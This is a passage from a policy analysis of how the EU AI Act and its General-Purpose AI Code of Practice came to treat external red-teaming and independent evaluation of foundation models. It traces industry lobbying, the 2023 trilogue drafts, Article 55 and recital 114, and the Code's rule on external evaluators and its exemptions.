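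The auditors did no more than they had to on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declines to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. The auditors held back even though the law they worked under requires them to have technical competence and gives them access to all relevant data. An evaluator who declined to give an opinion on how a foundation model behaves would have very little left to report.

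Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on matters the Commission was investigating. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks of its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising. In one case X told FTI that a separate assessment existed but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. Albert reports that X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round, and that BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

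One would expect this sequence when the company under audit chooses the auditor, and it fits the evidence from the Gujarat trial. There may still be innocent explanations. X might have changed auditors anyway, some EU audit regimes require rotation, and Holznagel allows that X may have complied less well than other platforms.

The companies had a point about expertise, but the Digital Services Act shows that a legal duty can attract auditors in little more than a year, though the skills to examine an algorithm developed more slowly. For foundation models, this delay would have justified starting with a few developers, allowing time before the duty applied and having a public body test the evaluators' competence, but it did not justify leaving outside experts out of the law.

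### No agreed standards

Google pointed out that red-teaming had no settled standards for how much access testers should get, which vulnerabilities they should look for, or how they should disclose their findings. This is a serious problem for any pass-or-fail test, because a provider could not know in advance what it had to achieve.

The lack of standards for foundation models weakens self-assessment at least as much as outside assessment, because self-assessment depends on standards more. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of biometric systems to use a notified body if they had not fully applied standards or substitute specifications. By that precedent, the lack of standards was a reason to bring in outside assessors for foundation models.

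Microsoft strongly supported harmonised standards as an aid to conformity assessment, and expected the first relevant ones in early 2025. Until standards covered foundation models, a provider doing purely internal checks would have designed the tests, run them and judged the results itself. Google proposed instead that providers should have an approach to red-teaming and disclose their methods. This would have let readers see how a provider had tested its model, but not whether the model did well.

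Still, the Digital Services Act audits show that hiring an outsider does not solve the problem. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly generous to offenders, but its auditor, EY, did not challenge the definition. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on another duty, the disclosure of paid promotion by influencers. Auditors found all eight compliant, although they apparently did not agree on what the duty was.

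The lack of standards was a strong objection to the mandatory certification that the Future of Life Institute wanted, because certifying that a model is safe requires some agreement on what "safe" means. Looking for specific dangers requires much less agreement. If an outside chemist gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the provider has a problem even if no standards body has published anything. Parliament had asked only for the "involvement" of experts, which could have meant this kind of search.

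### Trade secrets and security

Outside testing before release means showing a company's most valuable product to people it does not employ. Google worried that an individual tester could learn the secrets of several competitors, and that publishing the weaknesses testers find could put the public at risk. Theft is another danger, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in effect has the model. The seven companies had promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it, so they had some reason to be wary of a law that gave more people access.

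Some of these worries are about publication rather than testing. An evaluator can report a dangerous weakness to the provider and a regulator without publishing it. Audits under the Digital Services Act already work roughly this way. Auditors see confidential material, and the platform may remove sensitive information from the published report.

Auditors also routinely work for competitors. EY audited both YouTube, which Google owns, and Facebook. That makes it hard to argue that confidentiality rules out a shared auditor. But EY examined the platforms' algorithms only lightly, so its audits are weak evidence that competitors could share an auditor when the secrets are as sensitive as model weights.

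*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, describes technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the security risk of deeper access. For example, an auditor can examine a model's inner workings through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the weights, or work at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. These measures cost money and do not remove the risk entirely, because an auditor can still remember what they saw.

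A black-box test poses little threat to a company's secrets but may miss problems that a white-box test would reveal. Security is a good reason to decide case by case how much access an evaluator needs and who may read the report. Treating access as a last resort goes much further, because a regulator could then examine the model closely only after other methods had failed, and quite possibly after the model was on sale.

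### Proportionality and the precedent of product law

Microsoft's complaint about a "blanket" requirement was its best argument against the text Parliament adopted. Even if the text mentioned experts only as an example of an appropriate method, a small laboratory would have had to wonder whether it could safely leave them out.

The simple solution was to require independent evaluation only for models above a threshold, as RCG wanted. The negotiators' top tier would have had a similar effect. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft also argued for "focusing only on the most capable category of models", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. But in September it had asked negotiators to delete the requirement to involve independent experts, and this would have applied to every model, including the highly capable ones for which it had promised audits.

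Google opposed the proposed thresholds too. It argued that the amount of computing power used in training is a poor indicator of risk, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how carefully their developers tested them, and better methods keep making smaller models more capable. It preferred benchmarks of what a model can do. This is reasonable, but Google also wrote that such benchmarks were not yet well established, so it was rejecting a crude but available measure for a better one that was still largely undeveloped. Three months earlier, it had also accepted White House commitments whose scope depended on whether a model was more powerful than the current frontier, a criterion at least as vague.

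Google's other legal argument was that the AI Act belonged to product safety law, which relies on self-assessment and lets regulators check it afterwards. It wrote that self-assessment should remain the rule for foundation models "of any capability" unless there was a "concrete risk". Its description of the law is broadly correct, and the Commission's 2021 proposal supports it. But lawmakers tend to require an outside body where a failure could do serious harm. Google also urged lawmakers to think of "crash tests for cars", which weakens its case, because in the EU a national authority, not the carmaker, must approve a new car model before it goes on sale.

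Self-assessment is easier to defend when authorities can examine a product closely later, but the companies and their allies wanted to limit that too. Google wanted authorities to have access only as a last resort. The Polish Confederation Lewiatan wanted them to exhaust every other reasonable way of checking a high-risk system before they could examine the trained model. When a system fell into a high-risk category but the provider considered it harmless, Microsoft wanted the provider to keep its reasoning on file instead of notifying an authority. Each request has some merit, but together they would have left a provider's judgement of its own product with little outside scrutiny before release and not much more afterwards.

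### What insiders know

The argument that insiders know a model best is less prominent in the companies' papers, but it has the most scholarly support. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, several of them then at Google, made it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They observed that outside audits usually happen after release and that outsiders often cannot see training data, intermediate versions of a model or the reasons for design decisions. Internal auditors can see all of these and can raise problems in time to fix them.

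Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed an internal audit with five stages. The auditors define its scope, map the people and parts of the system involved, collect the design documents, test the system, and then compare the results with the company's stated principles before deciding what to do about the remaining risks. Raji, Smart and colleagues admitted that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which makes it difficult to stay objective.

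Jonas Schuett made a related case for the largest developers in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). His main concern was that senior managers may tell the board that the company has its risks under control, and directors usually have no way of checking. A separate audit team that reports to the board can test whether the risk management works and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett acknowledged that management may capture the team, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices.

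An internal auditor also depends on the company more than an outside one does, because an employee who writes a harsh report may lose a job rather than a client. Companies can shrink the whole team, too. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in 2023 that large technology firms had recently dismissed or cut back ethics staff, some of whom had warned about the dangers of AI.

Raji later made the case for outside auditors with Peggy Xu and colleagues in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They looked at audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and argued that AI policy had neglected the role of third parties. They did not think requiring audits would be enough, because results in other fields depended on how the system was designed, including who gets access and who oversees the auditors. The Digital Services Act audits have since supported that warning.

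Casper, Ezell and colleagues also weaken the argument that a company's own staff know its model best. When they wrote in 2024, outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. They explained that auditors with white-box access could mount stronger attacks and study how a model reaches its answers. Auditors could also design better tests if they had the developer's documentation and internal evaluation results. The company could therefore share much of what its staff know. A provider that gives evaluators only a chat window helps to create the gap in understanding that it then cites in favour of internal checks.

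Employees would keep some of their advantage even if outside experts had full access. They work with a model for months and can notice a problem halfway through training, when no outsider is present. This is a strong reason to require good internal checks, and perhaps an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Neither Microsoft nor Google proposed such a requirement in its 2023 paper.

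## The final law: internal or external testing, as the provider chooses

In October 2023 the negotiators considered a rule on outside testing that was much stricter than Parliament's. It came from Spain, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU and negotiated with Parliament for the member states. On 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue meeting, the presidency sent national ambassadors a note that described a possible compromise on foundation models but contained no draft articles on them.

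### The October plan for vetted testers

All providers of foundation models would have had to document how they trained a model, including the results of internal red-teaming, and evaluate it with standard benchmarks. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have needed "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers" before release and whenever they retrained the model. The presidency wanted the same external testing for general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning products that are built on foundation models and have a very large number of users. It suggested a cut-off of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

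Providers could have chosen testers from a register of experts and organisations vetted by a new AI Office inside the Commission, a system modelled on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Providers would have had to send the test results to the Office. Once a very capable model was on the market, independent auditors or researchers would have checked it regularly on the Office's behalf, but only for compliance with the transparency duties. The Office could have suspended a model as a last resort.

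This plan settled several questions that Parliament had left open in Article 28b. A public body would have decided who was competent to test, and the regulator would have received the results, including any unfavorable to the provider. But the provider would still have chosen its tester and presumably paid the fee. The pollution audits in Gujarat went wrong under that arrangement, so the plan's success would have depended largely on whether the Office removed lenient testers from its register.

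The presidency defined very capable models as those with capabilities beyond the state of the art. Nobody could measure this reliably, so it proposed using the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It didn't specify a threshold, but wanted one that would cover the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider above the threshold could have tried to show that its model did not belong in the group, and the Office could have added a model below it, notably after a warning from scientists.

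### A counterproposal from European developers

On 24 October, the day of the trilogue meeting, a group of smaller European developers also responded, in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The European AI Forum, a non-profit that represents the European AI industry, wrote it with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic.

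They worried about bureaucracy and higher costs, found the duties too vague, and opposed using computation to identify the riskiest models. They also denied any correlation between computation and capability. That goes too far, since developers pay for more computation largely because it tends to produce more capable models.

The group wanted to sort models by openness instead. Every provider would have to document its model and do internal red-teaming. A provider that also published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Providers of closed models would also need external red-teaming by testers vetted by the AI Office, and would have to send the Office the results. Independent auditors would check these providers regularly.

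These companies therefore accepted compulsory outside testing in the same month that Google called it disproportionate. They had a commercial reason to, because the leading closed models belonged mostly to their American competitors. Their exemption for open models is also hard to justify on safety grounds. Outsiders can examine a published model thoroughly, but nobody would have been required to, and a provider cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Still, the statement is good evidence that not all smaller developers thought outside testing was unworkable.

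### How the requirement for outsiders disappeared

A deal on tiers looked close after the October meeting. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models, and on 5 November the presidency presented a draft that would have imposed auditing obligations on providers of the most powerful models. But the Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful", while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

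On 7 November the presidency made a further proposal to give the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. "High-impact" models would undergo adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams", according to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by another law firm, Akin.

It is unclear whether "internal" meant the Commission's staff or the provider's. Akin describes the evaluations as something the Commission would have to use, so it could have meant the Commission's. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* fits that reading, since it says the Commission would carry out audits and could delegate them to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. In that case the proposal was at least as strict as October's. If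 the presidency meant the provider's staff, it had abandoned compulsory outside testing within three weeks. The final Act pairs "internal" with "external" in much the same way, and there the words plainly refer to the provider's testing.

The talks broke down two days later. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy led opposition to any rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic companies, particularly Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had endorsed compulsory outside testing of closed models only two weeks earlier.

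Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which they circulated on 18 November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. They suggested the card might include the results of bias studies and "red-teaming for security assessment", but did not say who should do the red-teaming. A governance body could check whether developers were using the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and any later ones would require repeated, uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment.

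The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The US had argued much the same in 2022, and both arguments are weak when the danger is in the model itself. The governments also opposed two tiers, even though the stricter one would have applied mainly to non-European companies. Their opposition makes more sense if France and Germany expected their own companies to reach the upper tier soon.

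Parliament was furious. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes an official who told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already considered moving the rules out of the Act and into later secondary legislation to end the impasse, but said delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups signed a letter supporting the Spanish approach, as the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* records.

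On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), the term in the final Act. At a technical meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code, but only alongside binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risks. They also raised the possibility of the AI Office evaluating models itself. The presidency refused to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

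The next day the presidency sent ambassadors a full draft, which the Council of the EU note describes as containing "only very limited obligations". It no longer included the vetted testers. Every provider of a GPAI model would have had to evaluate it, and those with systemic-risk models would also have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The draft did not require any red-teaming. It mentioned "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing" only in an annex on documentation, for providers that did any. Companies could have demonstrated compliance through a code of practice. If the Commission had approved the code, following it would have given them a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does in product law.

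Member states approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*. The final trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December.

| Draft | Which models | Who tests | Are outsiders required? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | All foundation models | The provider, by "appropriate methods" | No, independent experts are only an example | Mainly national authorities |
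| Presidency's plan, 17 October | All foundation models, with extra duties for "very capable" ones and for systems at scale | The provider for all models, plus vetted outside testers for the extra duties | Yes, for very capable models and systems at scale | AI Office |
| Presidency's proposal, 7 November | "High-impact" foundation models | "Internal or qualified external" red teams | Unclear, because "internal" could mean the Commission's staff or the provider's | Commission |
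| French, German and Italian non-paper, 18 November | All foundation models, in a single tier | Not specified | No | Possibly a governance body, with no sanctions at first |
| Council text, 28 November | All GPAI models, with extra duties above 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | The provider | No | Commission, through the AI Office |
| Final Act | GPAI models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The provider, with its own staff or outsiders | No | Commission, through the AI Office |

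### The systemic-risk tier and its threshold

The Act's testing duty applies only to GPAI models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products that others build on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

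It would be hard to test every model against that definition, so the Act starts by presuming that a model falls into the tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. This total can be estimated by multiplying the speed of the computers by the time they spent on training. A data centre that performed 10^18 useful operations per second would reach 10^25 in about 116 days, but need more than three years to reach the 10^26 in the November text.

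The tenfold reduction brings in models that the Council's draft would have left out. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal, reports that negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent July 2023 paper had given 10^26 as an example of the level at which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The analysis found no clear explanation of how the Act's lower figure relates to that danger.

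Any fixed threshold will also become less useful over time as smaller models improve. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or number of users. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

The Act does not require adversarial testing of a model that is below the threshold and that the Commission has not designated. The provider must document any testing and evaluation it does, with an exception for open-source models. Parliament's Article 28b would have required providers of all such models to find and reduce foreseeable risks.

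### What Article 55 and its recital require

Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", the Act's term for red-teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify who should do the testing, so a provider can use its own employees, a contractor or both.

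The Act mentions outside testers only in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the Act should require providers to carry out the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The recital adds that providers should do these evaluations in particular before they first put a model on the market, which Article 55(1)(a) does not mention.

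A recital explains why lawmakers adopted a rule. It does not bind anyone on its own, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to later amendments. If an article is ambiguous, a recital can decide between two plausible readings, but it cannot add a duty that the article lacks or override it. So even if recital 114 had mentioned only external testing, it would have been weak support for a general obligation to hire outsiders.

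The recital strengthens the position of a provider that wants to test without outside experts. Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, so a regulator might have argued that adversarial testing needs someone with no stake in the result. The recital makes that argument difficult because it lists internal testing first and joins the two options with "or".

The phrase "as appropriate" imposes some limit, since it implies that one option may suit a particular case better than the other. But the Act gives the job of testing to the provider, so the provider is the first to judge which option is appropriate, and it does not need permission to use only its own staff. The AI Office can disagree afterwards, and if the dispute reaches the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court decides. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court can interpret the Act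 authoritatively.

The Office would have its strongest case where internal testing was visibly inadequate. Suppose a provider tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but employed nobody who knew enough biology to judge the answers. The Office could argue that this testing did not reflect the state of the art, a requirement that is binding because it is in the article itself. This argument would be much harder to use against a large company with a competent internal team, even if the team had strong reasons to please its employer.

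The documentation rules also leave open whether testing must be internal or external. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, providers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluation methods and results. "Where applicable", they must also describe in detail the measures they took to conduct "internal and/or external adversarial testing". That phrase, "where applicable", is odd in a law that makes such testing compulsory for these providers. It seems to be left over from the November draft, which had nearly the same wording in its annex but did not require adversarial testing in its articles.

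Annex XI would let the AI Office see whether a provider had used outside testers, but only if the Office asked. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep the documentation up to date and supply it on request, whereas the October plan would have made them submit external red-teaming results automatically. The annex also does not require an outside tester's own report, so the Office may receive only the provider's description of the findings.

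### The role of codes of practice

The Act leaves much of the practical detail to codes of practice. Under *Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers should assess and manage systemic risks. The Office may invite providers to take part, and civil society groups, academics and "independent experts" may "support the process". Parliament had wanted independent experts to help examine the models.

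Codes are voluntary, but a provider may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow harmonised standards, so a code carries somewhat less legal weight than it did in the Council's November draft.

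The codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules, which gave companies a reason to cooperate. This arrangement postponed the dispute over outside testers. A code could call for external evaluation where the Act did not, but a provider could decline to sign and try to show that its internal checks were enough.

### What the companies got, and what Parliament kept

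Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove independent experts from the duties on foundation models, and it effectively succeeded. It also won its argument for concentrating on the most capable models. But it failed to limit providers' duties to "identified" risks. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce "possible" systemic risks, and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, a phrase Microsoft had wanted to delete.

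Google also got much of what it wanted, including no compulsory external red-teaming and a code of practice to settle the details for the most advanced models. Google (2023) had also asked negotiators to reject the separate tier for systems used at scale, and they did, although the Commission can still consider the number of users when it designates a model. Google's objections to a threshold based on computation failed, and the law requires adversarial testing, although Google had wanted it to leave the choice of method open.

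The American companies wanted the requirement for outside testers removed, but it disappeared after France, Germany and Italy had rejected binding rules altogether. Those governments were listening mainly to European companies, so Microsoft and Google may have owed part of their success to smaller competitors. The three governments did not get everything they wanted, because the Act has two tiers and puts binding duties in the law itself.

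Parliament gave up a good deal on the scope of the rules and on independent experts, though its own clause had mentioned experts only as an example of an appropriate method. In return it kept legal obligations to evaluate the most powerful models and reduce their systemic risks. The final text is stronger on these points than the Council's November draft, since it makes adversarial testing compulsory and applies the duties from a tenth of the computation set in that draft. Parliament also got the initial threshold into the Act, as it had demanded in early November. Its idea that the AI Office might evaluate models itself survived in the enforcement powers of Articles 90 to 92, which allow the Commission to appoint independent experts whom the provider has not chosen.

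## The Code of Practice and its rule on external evaluators, 2024–2025

The dispute over independent expert checks continued during the drafting of the Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the work and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

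All four versions asked signatories to involve outsiders, which goes further than the Act.

| Version | Operative words on testing before release | When the provider could rely on its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Not specified |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | If it could show that the model added no risk and it had enough expertise of its own, or if it found no qualified assessor |
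| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | "undertaken by independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified" | If the model was about as safe as an existing one, or if its best efforts to find an assessor failed |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | If the model is about as safe as an existing one, or if an early search ends without an appointment |

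### From an open question to a default duty

Under the first draft, published by the European Commission, signatories "will ensure" outside testing, which was firmer than Parliament's 2023 clause. The draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers, but did not specify how much testing was sufficient or who counted as independent. The drafters listed these as open questions and asked when outside assessment before release was appropriate, when it might be counterproductive, and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

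The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which followed five weeks later, answered some of them. The draft required a provider to use outside assessors for a particular risk if it could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The draft let the provider judge both points but required it to explain its answer in its Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office.

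Assessors also needed "sufficient levels of independence from the provider". This wording is close to the American edit of 2023, which required experts to be only "sufficiently" independent, although there is no evidence that the drafters took it from there. The drafters were more specific than the American edit, asking for contractual guarantees of impartiality and policies on conflicts of interest.

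Providers had complained that the first draft could lead in practice to a system of prior approval. The drafters replied that the Model Report was due only at release and that a provider could reject the assessors' advice if it recorded the disagreement. They also defended their list of cases by arguing that recital 114, which mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", allowed the Code to specify when each was appropriate.

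The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reversed the default by requiring, under Measure II.11.1, that a provider use outside assessors for every systemic risk it had identified unless an exemption applied. It also replaced the loose test of "sufficient evidence" with criteria for comparing two models, including benchmark scores. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude", though it thought the Code's safeguards overall had become much weaker since the first draft.

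The drafters also made concessions to providers. They delayed the duty until 2 November 2025 to give providers time to find assessors. They let providers reject an assessor who would not protect confidential information, even if that left no qualified assessor. They made clear that providers could choose their assessors and did not have to choose the AI Office.

### Microsoft's two papers

The lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag, holds two papers on the Code, which it lists as Microsoft submissions to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. Neither paper names the company in its text, so the attribution depends on the register.

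The main complaint about evaluators in the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, was that providers would have to give them enough time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft wrote that these requirements went far beyond the usual practice of admitting selected assessors under strict conditions. It preferred to leave room for other methods, such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The paper did not ask for outside testing before release to be optional.

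"Non-restrictive" was a poor word, but the second draft had made access subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. Time and computing power are also harder to dismiss as extras, because an evaluator without them will probably find little.

By April Microsoft was asking for much more, proposing in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code encourage outside assessment before and after release instead of requiring it. It argued that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". It added that the science of evaluation was young, that few outsiders could assess systemic risks, and that a mandate would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit.

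Microsoft was broadly right about the Act, but a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum, and a provider that objects can refuse to sign. A stronger version of Microsoft's argument is that signing is less voluntary than it looks. The law firm Freshfields predicted in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the finished Code would heavily influence how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission may therefore judge providers against the Code even if they haven't signed it.

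Microsoft also proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only when three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the internal expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had similar conditions, but either additional risk or a lack of expertise was enough to create the duty. Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would never have encouraged a company with a large safety team to use outside assessors, however dangerous its new model was, because the company would have had the expertise itself.

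(Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft asks for the removal of Measure II.11.1 altogether. The surrounding argument is about testing AI systems rather than models, so this may simply be a wrong number.)

Microsoft's 2023 objection to a blanket requirement no longer applied, because the Code's rule covered only models with systemic risk. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter said they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computation threshold within a few years. The objection could then apply again if the Commission does not change the threshold.

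### The shortage of evaluators, again

Microsoft's point about the shortage of external evaluators still held in 2025. In August of that year, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which Microsoft belongs, wrote that "few third-party organizations exist" to carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Supporters of a duty to use external evaluators largely agreed about the shortage but drew the opposite conclusion.

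Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued that a firm duty would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. They also pointed out that a carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, while a small European company building on a large American model usually has to accept the terms offered or go without the model. Independent test results would give that company some evidence about the model.

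Their comparison with other industries is less convincing. They write that the EU requires external assessment in "all safety-critical industries", which overlooks how much product law leaves to self-assessment. They also cite the Digital Services Act audits as a model, but those audits support their point about the market more than the case for rigorous testing.

### Pressure from Parliament's negotiators and from Washington

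In March 2025, Brando Benifei and other members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission about the third draft of the Code. They mainly objected that it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which in their view rewrote what lawmakers had agreed.

The duty to obtain outside evaluation applies only to risks that a provider has identified as systemic. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the final list of risks that every signatory must assess leaves it out. A provider therefore needs outside testing for discrimination only if it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk of its own model.

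In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its existing form, Bloomberg reported. The reports gave little detail about which provisions Washington wanted changed, so it is hard to link any particular edit of the evaluator rule to the letter. The Commission went ahead with the Code, which still included the duty to use outside evaluators.

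### The final rule

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the rule, which applies separately to each systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text.

Each signatory starts by identifying risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then look for other risks in wider categories such as public health and fundamental rights.

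For each risk, the provider must run its own model evaluations and also have independent external evaluators run theirs. Both are part of the full risk assessment that the provider completes before putting the model on the market. The lighter, often automated tests it runs during development do not require external evaluators.

The third draft of the Code called for external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final rule covers only the model evaluations. An external evaluator can therefore measure how well a model finds software flaws without reviewing the provider's attack scenarios or its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

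The chapter's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

This is far more than Parliament's Article 28b offered, but parts of it are still unclear. A single fee probably does not make an evaluator financially dependent and a contract that brings in most of its income probably does, but the Code sets no percentage for cases in between. It also sets no waiting period for former employees. The glossary does not define "associates", which could cover a testing company that shares a large investor with the provider.

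External evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. The chapter lists three possible signs of expertise for evaluation teams in general: a doctorate, a widely used test the team designed, or three years of relevant work. The second and third drafts also let the AI Office recognise assessors, but Appendix 3.5 does not mention this. The provider is the first to judge whether its chosen evaluator qualifies, whereas under Spain's October 2023 plan the AI Office would have vetted the testers.

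Providers must give evaluators adequate access to the model, as well as adequate information, time and computing power. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with the fewest safety measures. That could amount to white-box access, but the qualifier gives the provider some room to offer less. The provider needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers.

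### The two exemptions

A provider does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the provider's own. Finally, the provider must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

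The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
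3. There are no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and no other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in risk.

The provider must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark test makes the exemption fairly narrow. The comparison for every risk includes general capability, so a flagship model that clearly beats its predecessor should fail the test even if it is no better at biology. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model is more likely to qualify.

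The exemption still has weaknesses. It does not require anyone outside the provider to have tested the reference model, which may have qualified only because it was on sale before July 2025. A provider can also use each new model as the reference for the next, so several small increases could add up to a large one. The chapter does not require a new comparison with the original model.

The other exemption applies when a provider fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. A provider that uses this exemption must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

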